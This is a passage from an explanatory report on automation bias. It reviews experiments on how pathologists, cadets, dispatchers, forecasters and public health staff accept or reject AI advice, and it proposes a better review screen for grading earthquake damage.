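The weight on the model's estimate, *w*, was about 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Suppose a pathologist's own estimate is a correct 20%, and the model's is 40%. The final answer would be about 28% without time pressure and 30% with it. Both answers are above the 25% cutoff and the correct value is below it, so the classification is wrong either way, but the error is larger with the countdown. This may be why the countdown affected people's reliance on the model without changing how often the model misled them.

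Participants' estimates might have changed somewhat without the model's advice, since people rarely give the same estimate twice. Nobody repeated the task without the model, so the size of this effect is unknown. But estimates moved towards the model's advice even when it was poor, though less strongly, and ordinary inconsistency doesn't easily explain that.

Participants relied less on the model if they were more experienced or had been confident when working alone. Those who felt confident when they could see the model's answer relied on it more. A supervisor therefore shouldn't take a reviewer's confidence as a sign that they have checked the answer.

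### Cadets and the public

To test whether training reduces automation bias, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, were told whether that adviser had been extensively tested, and could change their answer.

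The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed. They counted cases in which someone changed an answer to match wrong AI advice. The public did this in 9.0% of rounds (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9% (20 of 516).

Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. The 702 members of the public each played five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 45% of them. That makes about 1,580 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 in the count. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and views and knowledge of AI. The cadets were still less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, but both rates are about twice the headline figures.

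The same counting problem affects the paper's figures for algorithm aversion, 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. If the advice was right in roughly half of the rounds, people would have had to reject correct advice more than eight times in ten to produce these figures. The figures more likely include participants who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. These counts therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice.

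Training may be one reason for the cadets' lower rate, but the groups differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so the public had more reason to take advice. The difference in their rates remained after adjustment for practice scores, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it.

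The AI label may not have mattered much either. Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, but nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Some of these changes may reflect ordinary deference to advice. The study also measured only errors of commission, because participants always received a recommendation before they could revise an answer.

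### Are experts less prone to it?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, though the count is approximate because their subgroups of the nine add up to ten. Five of the studies that found it recruited online workers for tasks outside their own jobs, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the seven studies in which experts did something close to their real work, three found much weaker evidence of automation bias and four found none.

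Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that online workers have little incentive to check carefully. That is plausible, but a bonus made no difference in Beck's experiment, and the workers there most often missed errors that required knowledge to spot. Experts may do better because they can see that an answer is wrong. The tasks also differed. In most of the studies that found automation bias, people had to predict something uncertain, which is harder to check than whether a tumour is visible in an image.

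Experts also accept machine errors. The pathologists had a rate of 7% even though the task was familiar. Rosbach and colleagues cite rates of 6 to 11% from earlier medical research, and a meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%.

### When dispatchers didn't act on correct alerts

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen that tested whether correct alerts help trained staff during real emergencies. Software monitored emergency calls and calculated every second how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. When it identified a likely cardiac arrest, it showed the dispatcher an alert in a random half of calls. The researchers analysed the 654 eligible calls in which a national registry confirmed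 an arrest.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial couldn't rule out a useful benefit. Blomberg and colleagues sized the trial to detect a 10-point gain in recognition, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The observed gain was 2.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +7, and recognising seven more arrests in every hundred would matter a great deal.

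The software flagged all 318 arrests in the first column, but dispatchers failed to recognise 22 of them. They had some reason to doubt the alerts, since 82% of those in their group were false. For most of the other arrests, the alert added little. Dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with about 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden.

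Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had acted on every alert during the study, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. This would have increased dispatches by 2.7% overall, with about 28 more ambulances sent for each extra arrest recognised. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free, but it doesn't look excessive for a condition in which minutes decide survival.

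The trial can't show whether dispatchers paid less attention when no alert appeared, because its main comparison left out the cardiac arrests that the software failed to flag, about one in seven of the total.

The European Union will soon require developers of software like Copenhagen's to address automation bias. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", in the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, as adopted in 2024, includes systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch or prioritise first responders, or triage emergency patients. It doesn't name outbreak alarms or damage maps, though a map that helps decide who qualifies for public aid might come under the entry on public benefits. Orrick's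 *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duty for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Awareness may not be enough, and none of the four experiments here tested whether warning people about the bias makes them resist it.

### Epidemiologists and damage analysts

None of the four experiments specifically recruited epidemiologists or damage analysts, so the results apply to them only to the extent that their work resembles the experimental tasks.

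The pathology study is the closest match for damage analysts, who also judge images by eye, often against a deadline and with a model's answer on the screen. The weight of 0.4 to 0.5 doesn't transfer, because analysts give a building a grade instead of a percentage, but the model's grade is still likely to influence theirs. The influence is probably stronger when the choice is between "minor" and "major" damage than when a house is flattened, since Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI most in cases of middling severity. They also warn that people tired from searching images may look only at what the AI has highlighted, which on a damage map would leave the unflagged buildings unexamined.

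A reviewer may defer to a first answer even when it comes from a person. That could be one reason the committee in the earlier research on building labels changed so many satellite labels that a reviewer had already checked, though poor image detail may explain much of the change.

Epidemiologists' work is more like the dispatchers'. Both receive many alerts, most of them false, and have to decide quickly which to act on. The main risk for epidemiologists is that they dismiss a real outbreak, particularly since real ones are so rare. Unlike Beck's workers, who had to do more when they disagreed with the machine, epidemiologists can dismiss an alert in a moment but have to phone hospitals if they accept it. Extra paperwork for each investigation could therefore make them miss more outbreaks instead of accepting more false alarms.

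Delphi's data reviewers sometimes traced an event to a different data point from the one the software had flagged, which is some direct evidence that specialists don't simply accept what the software shows them. But nobody counted how often they accepted a wrong point, so we can't calculate a rate of automation bias from this evidence.

An agency could measure that rate by planting known errors in the machine's labels for a practice set and having a second group grade the same images without the labels. If 7% of answers were wrong without the labels and 14% with them, about 300 answers per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Thirty analysts per group could provide that many by each grading ten mislabeled images, but the agency would need somewhat more analysts if some were much more careful than others.

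## Which interface designs help reviewers catch errors?

An agency whose analysts accept too many planted errors can change the interface they use. Some designs make reviewers stop and think before agreeing, and others give them something to compare the machine's answer with. Most of the experimental evidence comes from outside emergency work.

### Six designs and 20 pairs of meals

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six designs on 108 online workers with no medical expertise in diabetes. Each worker looked at 20 pairs of photographed meals and chose the meal in each pair that was more likely to keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable. An AI model also chose a meal from each pair.

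Workers answered three times for each pair: alone, after seeing the AI's choice, and after seeing one of six additions. The researchers randomly assigned 18 workers to each addition:

- a short written reason for the AI's choice
- the photographs with the foods marked and named
- the AI's confidence, beside an estimate of the worker's own chance of being right
- a form on which workers rated their own confidence and the AI's
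- questions about how the foods might affect blood sugar
- a chart of how often the AI and the worker had been right so far

The AI was wrong in 486 of 2,160 cases. This table covers the cases in which the worker's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Worker first disagreed | 203 | 481 |
| Worker then switched to the AI's answer | 94 (46%) | 200 (42%) |

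Workers were about as likely to switch when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so they were poor at telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy still rose from 64.6% to 67.5% because the AI, which scored 77.5% alone, was right more often than they were.

### Asking for a judgement first

Reviewers who grade a building before seeing the model's grade have to look at the building, which may reduce anchoring but may not stop them from deferring to the model afterwards. In the meal experiment, all participants answered alone first, and they still abandoned nearly half of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. No group saw the AI's choice at the start, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done even worse that way. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people slow down and reflect reduced their reliance on wrong advice.

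Whether or not answering first improves a reviewer's thinking, recording that answer helps identify cases where the reviewer and the AI disagree. In the meal experiment, workers and the AI initially disagreed in 684 cases, about a third of the total. Workers' final answers were correct in only 45% of these cases, while always accepting the AI's answer would have been correct in 70%. If an expert who was always right had settled these disagreements, overall accuracy would have been 87%.

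That calculation favours the expert, but it suggests that a first judgement is useful for finding cases that need another person. It won't find them all. In 283 cases the worker and the AI made the same mistake, so they didn't disagree.

It takes time for reviewers to judge each building before seeing the automated assessment. An agency could do this for a few hundred buildings, but for the 385,000 in Jamaica it would be practical only on a sample.

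### Showing how sure the machine is

A confidence figure can draw a reviewer's attention to doubtful outputs. It was also the most successful addition in the meal experiment, with a statistically significant gain in accuracy (p = 0.004).

This finding has two limitations. No group answered a second time without an addition, so some of the gain could have come from reconsidering. The display also included a language model's estimate of each worker's chance of being right, and the prompt for that estimate contained the correct answer to the current question. A low estimate could therefore have hinted that the worker's usual reasoning would fail on this pair. A working damage model couldn't provide that hint, because nobody yet knows the correct grade.

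A plain confidence figure is useful only if it matches the model's actual accuracy. If analysts check a random sample of buildings that the model graded with 90% confidence, they should find that about nine in ten grades are correct. If only seven in ten are, the figure will make reviewers more likely to overlook the other three. One worker in the experiment, who saw a confidence figure without the model's accuracy record, reasonably wrote, "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level."

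Even when the confidence figures are accurate, some confident outputs are wrong. In the earlier sampling example, these made up a third of all the errors, and a reviewer who opened only the doubtful buildings would miss them.

### Explanations, questions and past performance

The effect of the written reasons and marked photographs on accuracy is unclear because the paper reports contradictory results. The abstract attributes a significant gain to the written reasons. The results section attributes it to the marked photographs (p = 0.018), then a paragraph later reports no gain for them (p = 0.673). The discussion matches the abstract, so the written reasons probably helped and the results section probably has a labelling error.

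The paper is also inconsistent about the chart of past performance. The abstract calls its effect significant, but the results give p = 0.092, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Chen and colleagues report that people shown this chart or the marked photographs still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. In one place the paper describes the questions as improving people's ability to follow only good advice, and in another as reducing it. The results for the confidence form are consistent and show no significant gain. One worker explained that they had already made up their mind by the time they reached the form.

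With 18 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so a design that showed no gain may still help. The additions also had drawbacks. People rated the system as more complex after reading its reasons, and those who filled in the confidence form were less comfortable relying on the AI than those who read reasons.

Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, tested explanations with more expert users. Over five weeks in spring 2022, US National Weather Service forecasters and other participants, including researchers, mapped the chance of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind during particular hours that afternoon. Everyone had access to an experimental set of storm forecasts. One group also had AI guidance that gave each predicted storm's probability of producing each hazard. Clicking on a storm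 opened a chart comparing five measurements with those of past severe storms.

The group with the guidance made better maps. On a measure that rewards finding rare events while avoiding false alarms, professional forecasters with the guidance scored 20 to 25% higher for hail and wind than those without it, and more than 50% higher for tornadoes, though few tornadoes occurred. On 3 May, the guidance showed a threat of damaging wind in north-west Ohio that was barely visible in the underlying forecasts. Forecasters who had the guidance included the area on their maps, and damaging winds occurred there.

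However, they weren't significantly more confident than the other group, and they reported looking at more forecast products, so the guidance didn't save them work. Some participants said the charts helped them understand what the AI was using. Others found that the charts gave them too much to read, and many rarely opened them.

This trial is good evidence that AI guidance can improve a forecast, but weaker evidence about whether forecasters catch the AI's errors. Flora and colleagues scored the finished maps and didn't count how often forecasters accepted a wrong probability. They suspect that some participants may have trusted the guidance too much. Participants saw the probabilities and charts together, so the effect of the charts alone is unknown. Only an honour system kept the comparison group from looking at the guidance, which was on the same website.

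Earlier research by Gunning and colleagues found that explanations of AI outputs could slow people down or hinder them, and were mainly useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. Interfaces may therefore work better if reviewers can open an explanation when an output seems suspicious, rather than seeing one beside every output.

### Showing the source evidence

A system's explanation of its output can repeat the system's mistake, but a photograph, a hospital's daily counts or a sentence from a news article gives the reviewer something else to check the output against.

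In the meal experiment, the AI's questions mentioned pizza on a plate that had none, and workers noticed because the photograph was in front of them. One said the mistake made them want to choose the other meal, although a wrong detail doesn't prove that the AI's recommendation was wrong.

*Visualization techniques and graphical user interfaces in syndromic surveillance systems* (Moore, Edge and Kurc, 2008) describes outbreak-monitoring screens that show the received count beside the expected one. The main page of CDC's BioSense also listed the percentage of expected records that had arrived from each source. If an alert for vomiting appears on a day when one hospital has sent 200% of its usual records, the extra records are an obvious first explanation for the epidemiologist to check. Users could then open the data for a single source or look for a cluster on a map.

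These were descriptions of working systems, not tests. Delphi's reviewers later worked faster with a screen that showed charts of neighbouring regions beside each flagged count, but the team had also changed several other things.

Too much detail can make people ignore a tool. *The 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed Experimental Warning Program Radar Convective Applications Experiment* (Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that most forecasters in a 2019 test said they didn't use an existing detector of rotating storms. They distrusted it because of its many false alarms, their training told them to rely on the original radar data, and its results filled a large table that they couldn't move. The replacement marked each storm with a small icon and showed the details when the forecaster pointed at it. The 18 forecasters who tried the new display and detectors in 2021 considered them a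 big improvement, but the trial had no comparison group.

### Making correction as easy as acceptance

Making it easier to disagree with the machine should help reviewers correct more of its errors, but it may also lead to more wrong corrections. In the emissions-table experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who only had to mark a suggestion as wrong made more corrections, both right and wrong.

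Severe-weather forecasters have had unusually fine control over what they correct. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes yearly tests from 2014 to 2017 with about 30 forecasters. From 2015, software drew outlines around storms and estimated their movement and the chance of severe weather. Forecasters could divide this work with the software in four ways.

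| Level | Who draws the storm's outline? | Who supplies the other details? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecaster | Forecaster |
| 2 | Forecaster | Software, with changes by the forecaster |
| 3 | Software | Software, with changes by the forecaster |
| 4 | Software | Software |

In 2015, forecasters made about 60% of their forecasts entirely by hand. In 2016, the logs showed them leaving the outline to the software in more than 80%. The storm guidance had changed little, but the interface had a fault that discarded forecasters' changes to the software's outlines when they issued the forecast. Someone studying the 2016 logs could have wrongly concluded that forecasters were happy with outlines they had tried to fix.

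For 2017, the team removed the editing tools from level 3, so a forecaster had to take control of an outline before changing it. The share of outlines that forecasters changed rose from about 10% to 20%. They changed the storm's speed or direction in 40 to 50% of cases and rewrote the accompanying discussion more than 80% of the time. After the team replaced the software's simple default decline with a prediction of how the threat would develop, forecasters kept the software's probabilities about 30% of the time, up from 5%.

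These figures show which parts forecasters wanted to change, but not whether they were right to change them. A high override rate could mean that forecasters were carefully correcting poor output or needlessly changing good output.

The tests also showed that automatic drafts can create work for forecasters in two ways. In 2015 the software drew so many tornado areas that forecasters deleted them and started again, and they asked to keep drawing those areas by hand. The software also lost track of storms that split or merged. To fix this, the team kept the forecaster's version on the screen, hid any new automatic outline that overlapped it, and let the forecaster decide what to do. Corrections to damage maps need the same protection, since someone may rerun the model on buildings an analyst has already corrected when a new satellite image arrives.

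*Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (2025) reports that forecasters have since used this kind of guidance in real severe thunderstorm and tornado warnings. The tornado detector from the 2021 trial has also influenced warnings, according to the University of Oklahoma (2025), whose researchers helped develop it.

### Planting known errors

A supervisor can insert wrong outputs into the real queue and see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of luggage. This gives reviewers a reason to stay alert, and seeing errors more often might also help them miss fewer, since people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

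It can also help estimate how many errors remain. Suppose a supervisor plants 50 wrong grades among several thousand buildings, and analysts catch 35 of them, or 70%. They also find 84 real errors. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, then

real errors in total = 84 / 0.70 = 120

and 36 are still on the map. With only 50 planted errors the catch rate is uncertain, and the number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 65.

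Measuring analysts by how many planted errors they catch assumes that those errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and this assumption is weak. A supervisor can easily change an intact house to "destroyed", but it is much harder to plant a subtle case, such as a building whose walls have cracked under an undamaged roof. If the planted errors are obvious, analysts will appear better than they are. Planting errors also takes up review time, and the software has to restore every altered grade before anyone exports the map. It would take a trial with a comparison group to find out whether the practice helps damage analysts or epidemiologists catch more real errors.

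### A second reviewer or a second AI

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84%. But if half of the errors the first reviewer misses are invisible in the image, and the second reviewer catches 60% of the other half, the total is 72%. Adding the second reviewer then doubles staff time for a gain of 12 percentage points, which may be worthwhile for a list of condemned houses but not for a rough map of debris.

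The second reviewer should grade the building without seeing the first reviewer's answer, for the same reason that the first shouldn't see the machine's. One committee changed about one in five satellite labels after a single reviewer had checked them. This gives some direct support for a second look, though some of the changes may have been wrong.

A second AI is cheap enough to run on every building, including those the first one didn't flag. The two models may make the same mistakes, so it is safer to have a person examine the buildings on which they disagree than to treat agreement as confirmation. Reviewers still need to check a random sample of the buildings on which the models agree, because the models' shared errors will be among them.

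### Giving reviewers a written procedure

An agency can leave the screen alone and tell staff how to investigate what appears on it. Fifteen local public health agencies in Ontario took part in a randomised trial of this approach, which Rivera, Li and colleagues (2017) describe in *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response*. All of them monitored emergency-department visits for respiratory illness. Between October 2013 and February 2015, nine agencies received a procedure with three steps:

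1. Look for another explanation, such as missing or duplicated data.
2. Check whether the cases cluster by person, place or time.
3. Judge whether the alert matters to public health, given what else is known.

These nine agencies also received weekly alerts from a standard algorithm, but these alerts arrived about a week late and made up only 11% of all alerts in the study. The other six agencies kept to their usual practice. Staff recorded 1,969 alerts in logbooks.

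| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 942 | 1,027 |
| Checked for data errors | 24% | 8% |
| Any action | 41% | 55% |
| Any action, year 1 | 18% | 82% |
| Any action, year 2 | 58% | 38% |
| Looked again the next day | 28% | 37% |
| Told colleagues in the agency | 15% | 15% |
| Told hospitals or others outside | 9% | 8% |

The difference between the overall figures, 41% and 55%, reverses when the data are divided by year. An ice storm had disrupted the data in the first winter, and the second had a severe flu season, but Rivera and colleagues couldn't explain the change. Using a statistical model that allows for repeated alerts from the same agency, they found a significant reduction in actions only in the first year.

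Most of the overall difference also came from "watchful waiting", which meant checking the data again the next day. The researchers hadn't originally planned to count that as an action. Both groups told colleagues and outside organisations about nearly the same share of alerts.

Acting on fewer alerts would be an improvement only if staff were skipping false alarms rather than real outbreaks. Suppose 100 alerts include four real outbreaks. An agency that acts on 41 alerts and catches all four outbreaks has done better than one that acts on 55 and catches two. If the first agency caught two and the second caught all four, the second would have done better, even though each agency acted on the same number of alerts as before.

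The trial can't distinguish these cases, because no agency reported detecting an outbreak from the alerts. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the agencies with guidance may have been more discriminating. The extra checks for data errors offer some support for this, but they fell from 38% of alerts in the first year to 13% in the second, so even the procedure's most direct effect didn't last. The logbooks are also imperfect evidence, since busy staff may have copied earlier entries.

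### One damage-review screen, before and after

Imagine that a model grading earthquake damage in a town has labelled a two-storey house "DESTROYED, 97%" because the building outline is three metres out of place and includes rubble from the house next door. The analyst reviewing the entry sees a small image taken after the earthquake, the label in red, and a large button to accept the grade. To reject it, the analyst has to open a form, choose another grade and write a reason. The analyst sees rubble in the picture and accepts the grade.

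An improved screen shows images from before and after the earthquake, with the house's outline drawn on both. The analyst sees that the outline is misaligned, moves it, and grades the house "minor damage". The screen reveals the model's grade, "destroyed", only after the analyst has entered one. The software records the disagreement and sends the case to a colleague, who sees neither grade.

| Poor screen | Improved screen | Basis for the change |
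|---|---|---|
| No building outline | Outline drawn on both images | Direct: moving outlines changed 18 of 46 labels on one drone map |
| Only flagged buildings | Flagged buildings and a random sample of the rest | Direct: nobody can find missed damage in a list that leaves it out |
| One analyst decides | A colleague grades disputed buildings independently | Partly direct: committee review changed many satellite labels |
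| Model's grade comes first | Analyst's grade comes first | Inference from anchoring in pathology; meal experiment shows it isn't enough |
| Unexplained "97%" | Confidence with its record on checked buildings | Inference from the meal experiment |
| One click to accept, a form to reject | One click for any grade or "can't tell" | Inference from the emissions-table experiment, which also warns of wrong corrections |
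| A new model run replaces old grades | The analyst's grade stays until a person changes it | Inference from the storm forecasts |

Analysts need a "can't tell" button separate from "no damage", so that they can report that an image is too poor to judge instead of guessing. MapSwipe's volunteers didn't have that choice.

The improved screen is slower, and reviewing 400 buildings at 20 seconds each takes about two and a quarter hours. If analysts and the model disagree as often as people and the AI did about meals, a colleague will need about 40 more minutes to review the disagreements. An agency that can't spare this time could use the full procedure for buildings whose grade affects a family's claim or a search for survivors, and check only a sample of the rest.

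Since much of the design is based on inference, the agency should test it before a disaster. It could randomly give half its analysts the old screen and half the new one, with the same planted errors. If analysts catch 60% of the errors with the old screen and 75% with the new one, about 150 judgements of planted errors on each screen would usually be enough to detect the difference. The test should also include plenty of correct grades, to show whether the new screen makes analysts reject more of those too.
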